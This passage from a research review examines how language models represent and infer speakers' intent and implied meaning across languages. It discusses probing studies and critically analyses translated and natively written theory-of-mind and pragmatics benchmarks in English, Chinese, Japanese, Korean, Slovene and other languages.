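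The steering results need more caution than the probe results. Steering towards recognition also suppressed criticism that senders had requested. Among senders who asked for evaluation, the share who got feedback fell from 77% to 7% in one of the two smaller Qwen models, from 80% to 12% in the other, and from 68% to 42% in Llama. Kwon argues that the direction doesn't only control whether the model gives feedback, because it is nearly at right angles to a direction fitted to the replies. Even so, the steered Qwen models treated almost everyone as wanting recognition, so steering didn't help them respond to each sender's own wish.

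Kwon also compared the learned direction with 48 random ones of the same size. In Qwen-3B, steering towards evaluation rather than recognition added feedback to 14 of 24 replies. The most effective random direction changed 13. For the contrast between support and help, random directions worked as well as the learned one, so there is no good evidence that the probe found anything that controls those replies.

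Other researchers have found similar gaps between what a model's activity contains and what the model does. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) reports that a probe of Qwen 2.5 7B, given one hazardous and one harmless medical case, would rank the hazardous case higher 98.2% of the time, but the model's written answers flagged only 45.1% of the hazards. These percentages measure different things, so the difference between them is not a precise measure of the gap, but the model clearly missed many cases that the probe could pick out. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) reports that models playing games earned less than they could have by acting on either the beliefs decoded from their activity or the beliefs they stated.

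In related work on theory of mind, researchers in 2024 trained probes on Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-7B as the models processed false-belief stories, according to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). The probes could separately identify what a character believed and what was true, and steering along the directions they found changed the models' answers. These probes tracked the beliefs of a character in a story, whereas Kwon was looking for the purpose of the person writing to the model.

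Kwon, an independent researcher working alone, wrote all the messages and tested only open models from 2024 with at most 32 billion parameters. Outsiders can't repeat the experiment on closed models, because it requires access to their internal activity. The paper refers to a limitations section that it doesn't contain. It never states what language the messages were in, but all its examples are in English, so the results don't show whether the same models represent the intent of someone writing in Hindi.

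### Whether models share representations across languages

If a model represents a Hindi message in much the same way as an English one, a probe trained on English messages might also work on Hindi ones. If the model first converts the Hindi into something like English internally, giving it the original message could lose some of the same information as giving it a translation.

*Do Llamas Work in English?* (Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues, 2024) tested whether Llama-2, a family of models trained on about 90% English text, internally converts other languages into English. A model normally turns its internal activity into word probabilities only after the last layer. The researchers also applied this step to earlier layers, a technique called the logit lens. When they asked Llama-2 to translate the French word "fleur" into Chinese, the English word "flower" was more probable than the Chinese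 word in the middle layers, and the Chinese word overtook it only near the end. The researchers suggest that the middle layers represent concepts, which lie closer to English words than to words in other languages. They didn't conclude that the model was translating through English.

*Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* (Schut, Gal and Farquhar, 2025) extended this to whole sentences and found that the amount of English depended on the model. When models wrote Mandarin, an English equivalent appeared in the earlier layers for 71% of words in Gemma-2-27b but only 41% in Aya-23-35B, which was trained on 23 languages. Nouns and verbs often appeared in English first. Grammatical words did so much less often, at least in Aya and Llama-3.1-70B. That could matter for small words like the repeated *kya* in the holiday question. But the paper studied words that models were writing, so its results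 are only weak evidence of how a model handles a particle in a message it receives.

The logit lens may also overstate how much English models use internally. It can only express its results as words, so activity that belongs to no particular language still shows up as the nearest word. Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026), in *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, compared it with other methods on the same activity, in models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The logit lens gave a lot of weight to English. A method that compared the activity with what is typical of each language gave more weight to the language of the text, and the difference was especially large for models with moderate multilingual ability, such as Llama-3.1. Nobody knows the true internal language of a model, if it has one, so the comparison can't show which method is right. But because the methods disagree, the logit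 lens alone is weak evidence that a model "thinks in English".

Languages can also share representations that aren't based on English. In *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025) trained small models on five languages and identified features, which are recurring patterns of activity. Features in the middle layers were the most likely to be active in several languages. The same pattern appeared in a model trained only on French, German, Arabic and Chinese, without any English. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, found in 2025 that the same core features were active when it asked Claude for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, and that larger models shared more features across languages.

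This sharing seems to be weaker for languages with less training data. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) reports that when models solved problems with numerical answers, their internal processing was closer to English in high-resource languages than in low-resource ones such as Swahili. A shared representation of "flower" or "small" also doesn't imply a shared representation of what a sender wants, because inferring that depends partly on how people hint in a particular place.

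### Whether an intent probe works in another language

No published study appears to have trained a probe for a sender's intent in one language and tested it in another. *mOthello* (2024) did test probes across languages, but on a toy model that learned a board game from moves written in several artificial languages.

*Interpretable Cross-Lingual Alignment in Small Language Models* (Braun, 2026) is the closest work on implied meaning outside English. Braun probed a Japanese model with 1.5 billion parameters. On a task involving indirect refusals, such as trailing off after *chotto* ("a little") instead of saying no, a probe scored 0.95, but the model's preferred reply changed with the situation on only 43% of items. Braun concludes that the probe had picked up unintended differences between the two sets of prompts. On another task, which involved identifying an unstated subject, a probe did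 no better than guessing, yet the model's preference changed on 77% of items. The paper also reports accuracies that don't fit these percentages, so the exact numbers are doubtful. Still, the study illustrates that a successful probe may have detected the wrong thing, and that a probe's failure doesn't prove the model lacks the information. Braun didn't test whether a probe trained on English would work on Japanese.

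Results for other properties are mixed:

- **Grammar.** *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) reports that probes trained to detect grammatical English worked to some extent in other languages, while probes trained on other languages transferred less well.
- **Emotion.** In *AI shares emotion with humans across languages and cultures* (2025), researchers used features from English words to predict how pleasant or arousing people found Chinese words, and the reverse. But *A Shared Valence Axis Across Modern LLMs and Human EEG* (2026) reports that a measure of pleasantness taken from Qwen3-4B fell to chance on stories translated into Japanese, Arabic and Russian. A different model, built to be multilingual, did well on them. There were only nine stories.
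- **Harmful requests.** Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, found that the direction separating harmful from harmless requests in English mostly failed to carry over to Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili.
- **Figurative language.** Liu, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Steering for Figurative Language Generation*, steered models in one language with directions learned in another. The share of outputs with the intended figure of speech rose from 12.1% to 20.4% on average. Metaphor gained the most and sarcasm, which depends heavily on what the speaker means, gained the least.

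An English-trained intent probe might therefore work in some languages and models but not others. If it worked on Hindi messages written by Hindi speakers, and a classifier using only the words failed, that would be good evidence that the model represents the intent similarly in both languages. If the probe failed, researchers would need to train a second probe on Hindi to interpret the result. If the second probe worked, the model would be representing the intent, but differently from how it does in English. If the second probe also failed, the model might have missed the intent, or the researchers might have looked at the wrong layer or token.

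## The same test translated into several languages

Researchers often compare a model's abilities across languages by translating one test into all of them. The translated questions are parallel items, meaning they have the same content in every language. If a model gets 80% of them right in English and 60% in Japanese, the difference should come from the language, because the stories and correct answers are the same.

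This reasoning works only if the translation hasn't made the items harder or easier, and if the difference is too large to be chance. What researchers observe is a sum:

observed gap = effect of the language on the model + effect of the translation on the items + chance

Only the first term is about the model's ability in the language. To isolate it, researchers need good translations, plenty of questions, and ideally scores from people who speak each language.

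### Facts and beliefs in five languages

*XToM* (Chan, Yim and colleagues, 2026) uses 300 stories or dialogues from each of three English tests of theory of mind. In the ToMi stories, someone moves an object while another character is out of the room. In the FANToM conversations, people join late or leave early and miss what the others say. In the NegotiationToM dialogues, two campers bargain over food, water and firewood. GPT-4o translated everything into Chinese, German, French and Japanese, and three native speakers of each language corrected the translations. The resulting test has 3,023 questions in each of five languages, or 15,115 in total. The ten models tested all date from 2025 or earlier.

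Some questions are about facts, such as where the onion is now. Others are about beliefs, such as where a character who missed the move will look for it. A model that reads Japanese poorly should do badly on both kinds, whereas one that reads it well but loses track of who knows what should do badly only on beliefs. These are the percentages of FANToM questions that three models answered correctly:

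| Model | Questions | English | Chinese | German | French | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | Facts | 93.3 | 96.0 | 95.7 | 96.0 | 97.3 |
| DeepSeek R1 | Beliefs | 75.5 | 84.3 | 83.0 | 82.1 | 82.7 |
| GPT-4o | Facts | 89.7 | 89.7 | 90.3 | 87.7 | 91.7 |
| GPT-4o | Beliefs | 54.1 | 48.4 | 46.9 | 56.9 | 59.4 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Facts | 95.0 | 84.3 | 90.7 | 89.0 | 91.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Beliefs | 58.8 | 55.3 | 48.4 | 53.1 | 42.1 |

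All three models could find facts in every language, but they did much worse on questions about beliefs. With 318 belief questions per language, chance could easily produce gaps of 6 to 8 points. DeepSeek R1's 9-point gap between Chinese and English and Llama's 17-point gap between English and Japanese are probably too large to be chance. But English was DeepSeek R1's worst language, so these gaps don't show that models are generally better in English. *CogToM* (2026), another test of theory of mind, similarly reports that most models scored nearly the same in English and Chinese, and that most of the recent ones did slightly better in Chinese.

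Each belief question had two options, so guessing would score 50%. Llama scored 42% in Japanese, which means it tended to pick the wrong option rather than just guessing more. In one example from Chan and colleagues, the wrong option is that a latecomer knows what the others discussed before he arrived. A model biased toward answers in which everyone knows everything would choose such options even if it understood the Japanese perfectly.

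This also makes one of their more hopeful results hard to interpret. Training the small Llama-3.1-8B on English belief questions raised its score in Chinese from 31% to 49%, almost as much as training on Chinese ones. The skill might have carried over from English, but 49% is about what guessing would give, so the training may only have stopped the model from choosing the wrong option most of the time.

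Chan and colleagues then checked whether each model gave the same answers in all five languages. Across models, this consistency correlated strongly with accuracy on fact questions (0.89) but not with accuracy on belief questions (-0.08). They conclude that the models lack robust reasoning about beliefs across languages.

Part of the contrast follows from arithmetic. A model that answers 95% of questions correctly in each of five languages must get at least 75% of them right in all five, so high accuracy guarantees considerable consistency. A model can also be consistently wrong. GPT-3.5 answered only 10% to 20% of the belief questions correctly, depending on the language, so it must have been wrong in all five languages on at least 30% of them. If that counts as consistency, very weak and very strong models can both be consistent, and the correlation between accuracy and consistency can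 be near zero even if better models more often get a question right in all five languages.

Some of the inconsistency may also come from chance rather than language. Chan and colleagues used settings that let a model's answers vary at random, so a model might have given two different answers to the same English question. They don't report how often this happened. *Rethinking Cross-lingual Gaps from a Statistical Viewpoint* (2025) found that gaps between languages on knowledge tests, including GPT-5's, came mostly from less confident and therefore more variable answers. Nobody seems to have checked whether this is also true of questions about beliefs.

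The gaps also depend on the prompt. Adding "let's think step by step" widened GPT-4o's gap between English and Chinese from 6 points to 13. It lowered DeepSeek R1's scores to between 65% and 67% in every language, which erased its advantage in Chinese. This drop is odd because R1 reasons before answering anyway. It may be a mistake in the paper, which also gives Qwen3 the same six scores in English and Chinese. On the ToMi stories, Llama-3.3-70B's score in Japanese rose from 69% to 81% when only the short instructions around the story and question were in English, so the language of those instructions accounted for almost half of its 28-point gap with English.

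### Intentions and goals in negotiations

The negotiation dialogues are the part of XToM closest to goal inference. One task tests communicative intent. The model reads something a camper says and chooses which of nine labels describe the intention behind it, such as finding out what the other camper wants, appealing to fairness or building rapport. Another task tests underlying goals by having the model work out how much each camper wants food, water and firewood.

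The intent scores below are F1 scores, which combine the share of the model's chosen labels that were right with the share of the right labels that it chose. The goal scores are the percentage of cases in which the model ranked all three items correctly.

| Model | Task | English | Chinese | German | French | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | Intent | 49 | 45 | 45 | 45 | 45 |
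| GPT-4o | Intent | 49 | 46 | 47 | 48 | 45 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Intent | 42 | 39 | 40 | 42 | 45 |
| DeepSeek R1 | Goals | 66.5 | 57.8 | 63.7 | 62.5 | 55.2 |
| GPT-4o | Goals | 55.8 | 42.6 | 53.5 | 53.3 | 51.5 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Goals | 52.8 | 48.7 | 56.3 | 48.5 | 45.3 |

The language made little difference to how well models identified intent. DeepSeek R1 scored 4 points higher in English than in any other language, but Llama scored highest in Japanese, and differences this small could be due to chance. Scores were low in every language. It's unclear how much of this is due to the models' limitations, because people might also disagree about whether a remark appeals to fairness or promotes coordination, and Chan and colleagues give no human scores.

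The gaps are larger for goals. DeepSeek R1 scored 11 points higher in English than in Japanese, and GPT-4o scored 13 points higher in English than in Chinese. To infer a camper's priorities, a model has to combine hints from the whole dialogue, so small misunderstandings may add up.

But the translation may also have contributed. The Chinese instructions translate "firewood" as *huǒchái*, which means "matches". If the dialogues contain the same mistake, a camper worried about a cold night seems to be asking for matches. If they don't, the answer options don't fit the dialogue. The mistake can't explain DeepSeek R1's low score in Japanese, because the Japanese instructions translate the word correctly, but it might explain some of GPT-4o's unusually low score in Chinese.

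The corrected Chinese dialogues received an average quality score of 99.74 out of 100. To calculate such a score, annotators count the errors in a translation, weight them by type and severity, and divide the total penalty by the number of words:

quality = (1 − total penalty / number of words) × 100

The average Chinese dialogue has 187 words, so a translation with one error and a penalty of 1 would still score 99.5, even if the error changed the word the answer depended on. A total penalty of 9 would give a score of 95.2, just above the pass mark of 95. A high score means that a translation has few errors for its length, but the clues to the sender's goal may still be lost.

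### Items that change in translation

Other tests had less thorough translation checks. *Multi-ToM* (Sadhu, Khan and colleagues, 2024) tested six models on 502 theory-of-mind questions in Arabic, Bengali, Chinese, English, French, Hindi and Russian. GPT-4o translated the questions, and GPT-3.5 criticised and revised the translations. The researchers then translated many of them back into English with Google Translate to check that the story had been preserved.

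They found that the type of task mattered more than the language. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores in English, for example, ranged from 50% to 95% across types of task, while its scores on questions about intentions ranged from 75% in French to 93% in Chinese. This comparison depends on which tasks and languages the researchers included. They also found that models did better in languages with more training data. On the hinting task, the most similar to the mother's question about the holiday, Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 19 of 20 questions right in English and Chinese, 18 in Arabic, French, Hindi and Russian, and 14 in Bengali. With so few questions, the Bengali result suggests a weakness but doesn't establish one.

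Some of the French items seem to have lost part of their text. French versions were longer than English ones for seven of the eight types of task, but the French stories about ambiguous situations averaged only 82 tokens, compared with 152 for the English ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 39% on these stories in French and 83% in English. It scored 75% on another French version, which had added cultural details and averaged 163 tokens. The missing text is the most likely explanation for the 44-point gap. Anyone who saw only the scores might have concluded that Claude was bad at understanding ambiguous situations in French.

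The items weren't strictly parallel even when the text was complete. GPT-4o was prompted to adapt idioms, festivals and place names to the target language, so the supposedly direct translations could differ in content.

An accurate translation can also change an item's difficulty. Mandarin has a verb, *yǐwéi*, that means "to think something falsely". *The roles of language and executive function* reports that Chinese-speaking children do better on false-belief tasks when the question contains such a verb. A translator who renders "think" with *yǐwéi* instead of a neutral verb therefore gives away part of the answer.

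On the Japanese version of XToM's ToMi stories, DeepSeek R1 correctly answered 96% of the questions about what one character believed about another's belief, but only 37% of those about a single character's belief. Its English scores were close to 100% and 85%, respectively. A model that can do the more complicated reasoning in Japanese should be able to do the simpler kind, so a change in wording during translation may explain the low score on the simpler questions.

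Memorization can also distort comparisons on these stories. When Chan and colleagues asked GPT-4o for examples from ToMi, it reproduced the test's stories or their patterns in 36 of 100 trials in English but only 9 in French. A higher score in English might therefore partly reflect memorization of the original test. Chan and colleagues found no such matches for FANToM or NegotiationToM.

Researchers have studied the effect of translation errors more systematically outside theory of mind. Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation*, found that errors in machine-translated tests were associated with lower accuracy, even after accounting for whether models could answer the English originals. Peter, Vilar and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap... or Not?*, examined a popular set of translated maths problems on which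 models did worse in other languages than in English. The gap mostly disappeared once they dealt with translation errors and scoring problems.

Better translation doesn't remove every gap, though. *XLGoBench* (2026) uses algorithmic puzzles, such as finding the shortest path through a network, which researchers can translate with simple templates. Models did almost perfectly on the easy puzzles in every language, but gaps appeared as the puzzles got harder. *XLGoBench* also tested Gemini 3 Flash on templates translated back into English, and concluded that bad translation wasn't the cause. A model can therefore reason better in some languages than in others, and the difference may appear only when the reasoning is hard enough. That could be one reason XToM found larger gaps for beliefs than for facts.

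### When people's scores differ too

People's scores on a translated test can show whether translation has made it harder. For *SOCIALEVAL*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2025) hired screenwriters to write 153 branching stories in Chinese. GPT-4o translated the stories into English, and professional translators reviewed the translations. A model plays the main character, who has a goal such as escaping a bully, and chooses what to say at each turning point. The score is the percentage of stories in which the character achieves the goal.

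All 19 models did worse in English, by 1.4 to 4.7 points. This would be surprising if the language were the only difference, since models usually have more training text in English. But people also did worse in English, achieving the goal in 55.2% of stories compared with 61.8% in Chinese. A fairer measure of a model's language gap therefore subtracts the human one:

adjusted gap = (model's Chinese score − model's English score) − (people's Chinese score − people's English score)

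DeepSeek R1, the best model in both languages, scored 47.1 in Chinese and 45.7 in English, a drop of 1.4 points. People's scores dropped 6.6 points, from 61.8 to 55.2, so the adjusted difference is 1.4 − 6.6 = −5.2. This suggests that the English test was harder and that the added difficulty affected the model less than it affected people. The unadjusted scores alone suggest that the model is better at pursuing social goals in Chinese.

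The adjustment depends on the human scores, which came from 20 graduate students who played 14 stories in each language, so a few choices could have changed the averages noticeably. In a second task, people and models had to pick the remark that best showed a particular social skill, such as persuasion. People scored 80.2% in Chinese and 79.1% in English, and DeepSeek R1 scored 77.6% and 75.4%, so the model's score fell slightly more from Chinese to English than people's did. Choosing remarks that lead to a good outcome also takes more than inferring what somebody wants, so a model could score low without misreading the other characters.

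### Cues that an English original can't supply

XToM's items started in English, so every clue needed for the correct answer was already in the English text. This limits what even a perfect translation can test. Japanese speakers have to choose verb forms that show how polite they are being, and suddenly formal speech between friends can be a sign of annoyance. A translator has to choose some level of politeness for the Japanese version, but the correct answer can't depend on it, because the English has no such clue. Chan and colleagues removed another possible clue when they replaced characters' names with labels such as "Person 1" to avoid bias. As a result, nobody in those stories is addressed by a word that reveals a relationship, like the mother's "Beta".

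If 30 of 100 messages written by Hindi speakers contain a hint that has no English equivalent, a model might understand all 100 in Hindi but only 70 in English translation. If researchers instead wrote 100 messages in English and translated them into Hindi, none would contain a hint of that kind. The model could score 100% in both languages, and the researchers might wrongly conclude that translating Hindi messages into English is harmless.

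Good scores on such items still show that a model can read a language and reason about people in it when the text contains the same clues as an English text would. If the translation is sound, bad scores suggest that the model will also struggle with messages that native speakers write.

SocialEval is more relevant to what translation into English loses, because its stories were originally in Chinese. Both people and models did worse on the English version. This could be because the translation dropped some of the clues, because the English dialogue was awkward, or because readers didn't know how a Chinese student would normally approach a teacher for help. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that cultural differences may remain in the translation. Their scores are averages over whole stories, so they can't show which remarks, if any, became harder to interpret in English.

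## Tests written or adapted by native speakers

A test written in English can't contain clues that English lacks, and translation can destroy the clues it does contain. One English test item is a joke about a famous French mime who has died. The correct punchline is the doctor's remark "He went quietly", which can mean that the mime died peacefully or that he made no noise. In *From Polyester Girlfriends to Blind Mice*, Brglez and Vintar (2025) describe the problem of translating this item into Slovene, where the word for "quietly" doesn't have both meanings. A literal translation would have had no funny answer, so they wrote a new joke. In it, a circus has dismissed two clowns suspected of theft, and a reporter asks whether there was any trouble. The spokeswoman replies that they left "without a circus", which in Slovene also means without a fuss.

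The new joke is a culturally adapted item, a translated question whose names, idioms and references are changed to preserve the implied meaning. Other test makers avoid translation and use native items, which they write or find in the language of the test, as Singh and colleagues did for *VakyArth*.

Many items of this kind become wrong or confusing when translated literally. For *Multi-lingual and Multi-cultural Figurative Language Understanding* (2023), annotators checked Google's translations of English figurative expressions and judged 13% of the French, 21% of the Japanese and 40% of the Hindi translations incorrect. They also found that 17% to 20% of the expressions would make little sense to people from the target culture. A better translation program would make fewer mistakes, but an accurate translation can still refer to a custom that its readers don't know.

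Studies of knowledge tests suggest that translation works worst for local content. Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026), in *Gold vs. Translation*, gave 29 models a translated English exam and several tests written in Nordic and Baltic languages. Scores on the translated exam helped predict performance on Swedish entrance and professional exams, even after accounting for model size and proficiency in Swedish. They didn't significantly help predict performance on questions about Swedish people and events, but those were also the only questions without answer options, which may explain part of the difference. In Chinese, according to *The Bitter Lesson Learned from 2,000+ Multilingual Benchmarks* (2025), scores on a native knowledge test had a correlation of 0.68 with people's preferences between chatbots, compared with 0.47 and 0.49 for two translated tests. Neither study covered implied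 meaning, but hints depend on local habits, so they are probably more like the questions about Swedish people and events than the exam questions.

### A Korean test in five languages

Park, Lee and colleagues (2024) wrote the 300 questions in *MultiPragEval* in Korean and adapted them into English, German and Chinese. Korean linguists revised machine translations, and native speakers of each language checked the results. In one English item, Emily asks Charlie why he has so many oranges, and he says, "My uncle lives in Florida", which implies that his uncle sent them. The Korean original uses tangerines from the island of Jeju, the German version uses wine from Freiburg, and the Chinese version uses raisins from Xinjiang.

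Sixty questions test literal meaning and the other 240 test implicature. These are the percentages of implicature questions that four of the 15 models answered correctly:

| Model | English | German | Korean | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 85.0 | 82.8 | 87.1 | 76.7 |
| GPT-4 | 75.3 | 72.5 | 81.3 | 68.8 |
| Solar-10.7B | 59.3 | 55.7 | 49.0 | 46.4 |
| Qwen1.5-14B | 53.3 | 43.1 | 49.7 | 50.0 |

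The two strongest models did best in Korean, although they had probably seen far more English text. Park and colleagues suggest that the models may have trained on an earlier version of the Korean questions, or that the implied meanings became less clear in the other languages. The researchers didn't test any people, so they can't tell from the models' scores which explanation is right.

Brglez and Vintar's experience supports the second explanation. When they adapted the English version into Slovene, they found some items so unclear that they had to machine-translate the other versions to work out what the writers meant. In one item, a wrong answer says that Emily was disappointed because she "went to a forest beach instead of a beach".

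Translation students adapted the test items into Slovene and two linguists revised them. As a check, 57 people then answered 50 questions each, and they agreed with the official answers about 85% of the time. GPT-5 scored 81% when the question after each story was in Slovene and 82% when it was in English. Llama 3.3 70B scored 77% and 79%, and a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model scored 43% and 51%.

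GPT-5 therefore came close to people overall, but not on every kind of hint. When a speaker implied something by saying more or less than the situation called for, people chose the official answer more than 80% of the time and GPT-5 less than 70%. When the speaker was vague or long-winded, both chose it about 67% of the time. Since about a third of native speakers' answers to those items differed from the official one, some of the model's answers that were marked wrong may also be reasonable interpretations.

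GPT-5 scored 99% on a second Slovene test, which covers irony, metaphor and humour. The test has no human baseline, and its English originals were already public. Brglez and Vintar warn that models may have seen the originals in training, or may work through English because the adapted items still resemble the originals. They recommend building future tests from native material.

### The same Korean sentence with two purposes

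For *Evaluating Large language models on Understanding Korean indirect Speech acts*, Koo, Lee and colleagues (2025) wrote 240 native Korean items in pairs. Both items in a pair contain the same sentence, but only one uses it as an indirect speech act. In one item, "It's nice outside" answers a wife's question about the weather. In the other, a wife says it to her husband, who has spent the day on the couch, to suggest that they go out. The answer options include both interpretations and two unrelated ones.

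Fifty-two people in their twenties or aged 30 took the test, along with 12 models from 2024 or earlier. The people scored 77.6% overall, Claude 3 Opus 71.9%, GPT-4 71.4% and Solar 65.0%. Their scores on the two kinds of item were very different:

| | Direct | Indirect |
|---|---|---|
| People | 75.2 | 80.1 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 69.2 | 74.7 |
| GPT-4 | 84.7 | 58.1 |
| Solar-10.7B | 84.4 | 45.6 |

GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus were almost equal overall, but GPT-4 did better than people on direct items and much worse on indirect ones. A tendency to take sentences literally would explain both results. All the models except Claude 3 Opus did worse on indirect items, so most of them seem to have had this tendency. A general weakness in Korean is an unlikely explanation for GPT-4's low score on indirect items, because its score on direct ones was unusually high. A test with only indirect items would not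 have revealed that high score.

Some of the official answers are unconvincing. In one item, a restaurant employee tells people waiting in line, "It's sold out." The official answer is that he is suggesting they go elsewhere, but all 52 people and all 12 models said he was giving information. Since no native speaker chose the official answer, it is probably wrong. The employee may well want the customers to leave, but the question was about his communicative intent, not his underlying goal. Items like this may help explain why people scored only 72% on indirect requests and suggestions, compared with 91% on indirect praise and other expressions of feeling.

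Models that were good at understanding hints in English tended to be good at it in Korean. Across 11 models that took both tests, the rank correlation between scores on Korean indirect items and *MultiPragEval*'s English average was about 0.6. Koo and colleagues report 0.73, but they seem to have shifted the columns of English scores by one, which would mean their figure covers only one type of English item.

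Koo and colleagues also had four models explain the speaker's intention in their own words. Llama 3 8B wrote 77% of its explanations in English, although every prompt was in Korean. The scores for the models' explanations are hard to use because the paper reports Claude 3 Opus's score as 65% in one place and 90% in another.

### Short scenarios and television dialogue

*PILAPS*, published in November 2026, combines adapted and native items. It has 1,886 questions, half in English and half in Mandarin Chinese, and covers eight phenomena:

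| Set | Items per language | Where the Chinese items come from | What the items test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short written scenarios | 165 | Adapted from English | Coherence, deceit, humour, indirect speech, irony, broken conversational rules, metaphor |
| Brief dialogues | 718 | Adapted from English | Whether an indirect reply means yes or no |
| Television dialogue | 60 | A Chinese sitcom | Humour, irony, broken conversational rules |

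In one scenario, a woman breaks a conversational rule by telling her date "I live on the moon" because she doesn't want him to know her address. For every scenario, three language models each proposed a Chinese version, and annotators chose the best one and revised it. The researchers dropped five English jokes because their puns wouldn't work in Chinese. This kept the English and Chinese versions matched, but it removed some of the meanings that are hardest to translate.

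The researchers tested DeepSeek-V4-Flash, three Qwen3 models, Gemini-3.5-Flash and three Llama 3 models. They turned off or minimized the models' built-in reasoning, so the scores may understate what some models can do.

Humour, irony and broken conversational rules are tested with both written scenarios and television dialogue. Across these three tasks, the models averaged 65.1% on the scenarios and 49.6% on the dialogue in English, and 60.8% and 47.8% in Chinese. Every model had a lower average on the dialogue in both languages. The dialogue comes from *The Big Bang Theory* and the Chinese comedy *My Own Swordsman*, and a reader has to combine clues from several turns to understand it. Scores on short, purpose-written items are therefore likely to overstate how well a model would understand ordinary conversation.

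Ten native speakers of each language also answered the television questions. Gemini-3.5-Flash, the best model, did better than they did on five of the six tasks:

| Task | Gemini, English | People, English | Gemini, Chinese | People, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humour | 78.3 | 66.0 | 85.0 | 66.5 |
| Irony | 95.0 | 85.0 | 95.0 | 90.0 |
| Broken conversational rules | 86.7 | 79.0 | 90.0 | 91.0 |

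The human scores are rough because they come from only ten people per language, all students at Cambridge. Each task has 20 items, so a single item is worth 5 points, and the 1-point difference on the last Chinese task is not meaningful. Gemini's lead in humour may partly reflect memorisation, because the correct answer is always the original punchline and the scripts may have been in its training data. The researchers changed the characters' names and shortened the scenes but kept the wording of the dialogue. Memorisation would help less with the other two tasks, because the researchers wrote those answer options themselves.

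DeepSeek-V4-Flash averaged 81.7% on the Chinese dialogue, close to people's 82.5%, but only 70.6% on the English, where people averaged 76.7%. None of the other six models averaged more than 60% in either language.

### Literal errors and prompts about the speaker's mind

When models answered a written scenario incorrectly, they usually chose the literal interpretation. On average across tasks, these errors made up 79% of their mistakes in English and 66% in Chinese. Most of the example items have one literal option among three or four wrong ones, so random mistakes would have produced a much lower share.

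On the television dialogue in English, 52% of models' mistakes were literal, compared with 42% of people's. In Chinese, the figures were 47% and 15%. The difference was largest for Chinese irony, where 76% of models' mistakes were literal, compared with 15% of people's. People made just 20 mistakes on that task, so their percentage is imprecise, but a gap this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

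The researchers then asked models to describe what the speaker was thinking, feeling or intending before they answered. This raised average accuracy on the television dialogue by 3.3 points in English and 5.9 in Chinese. On the written scenarios, it reduced the share of mistakes that were literal readings by about 6 points in each language. Asking models to reason step by step, without mentioning the speaker's mind, slightly increased that share.

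The benefits were uneven. Across all tasks, Llama-3.3-70B gained 6.5 points in Chinese, while Gemini lost between 1 and 2 points in each language. As literal errors became less common, other wrong interpretations made up a larger share of the remaining mistakes, so a model that avoids the literal reading may still not find the right one. The most effective version of the prompt also included a question about what the speaker meant beyond the words' literal meaning, which reveals that there is a hint.

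A test of idioms suggests that models aren't always biased towards literal interpretations. For *Multilingual Idioms in Sentences and Conversations Across High-, Medium-, and Low-Resource Languages* (2026), Almheiri, Elbouardi and colleagues had native speakers collect 2,278 idioms in 18 languages and dialects. Each idiom appears in a figurative context and, where possible, in a literal one, such as "kick the bucket" in a story about somebody's foot. In Chinese, Japanese and Russian, GPT-5.2 interpreted 97% of the figurative uses correctly but only 35% of the literal ones. It may tend to choose the most familiar meaning, which is figurative for an idiom and literal for most other sentences. But the test question was "What does the phrase mean?", which could also lead a model to give an idiom's dictionary definition regardless of context.

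The idiom test also covers languages that few other tests include. In 12 languages and dialects with little training text, such as Yoruba, Javanese and Moroccan Arabic, GPT-5.2 interpreted 87% of figurative uses correctly and Gemini 2.5 Pro 95%. Writing natural dialogue was harder. When Almheiri and colleagues had GPT-5 write conversations containing the idioms, native speakers had to rewrite almost everything in Yoruba, Minangkabau and Emirati Arabic. Test makers in such languages still need native speakers to write or thoroughly revise their items.

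### Whether models do better in their developers' language

*PILAPS* includes four models from companies that work mainly in English and four from Chinese companies. Averaged over all the tasks, the first group's score fell from 66.1% in English to 56.3% in Chinese, while the second group's rose from 67.4% to 70.7%. Most of the Chinese items are adaptations of the English ones. If the adaptation had simply made the items harder, both groups should have done worse.

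But three of the four models in the first group are Llamas. Their scores fell by 11 to 15 points, while Gemini's fell by only 0.6. The pattern held when the researchers left out any one model, but at least two Llamas always remained in the group. The researchers describe the link with a model's origin as an association, not a cause. One likely explanation is training data, since only about 8% of the Llama 3 models' data was multilingual, while DeepSeek has reported a heavy emphasis on Chinese.

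Older results also suggest that a developer's home country is a poor guide to which language its model handles best. In *MultiPragEval*, Solar, from a Korean company, scored 10 points lower in Korean than in English. A harder Korean test can't explain the drop, because GPT-4 did better in Korean. Solar was 16 points behind GPT-4 in English and 32 points behind in Korean. The Chinese model Qwen1.5-14B also scored lower in Chinese than in English, but so did GPT-4. Qwen was 22 points behind GPT-4 in English and 19 behind in Chinese, which is consistent with a small home advantage. In XToM, the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 did better in Chinese than in English on some tasks but not on others.

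Extra training in a language doesn't guarantee a better result either. GaMS, a 27-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2 trained further on Slovene, scored 65% on Brglez and Vintar's larger test. The newer Gemma 3 of the same size scored 75% without that training. Brglez and Vintar didn't test Gemma 2, so we can't tell whether the Slovene training helped. Still, someone choosing a model for Slovene messages could do worse by picking the one made for Slovene.

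### Comparing scores between languages

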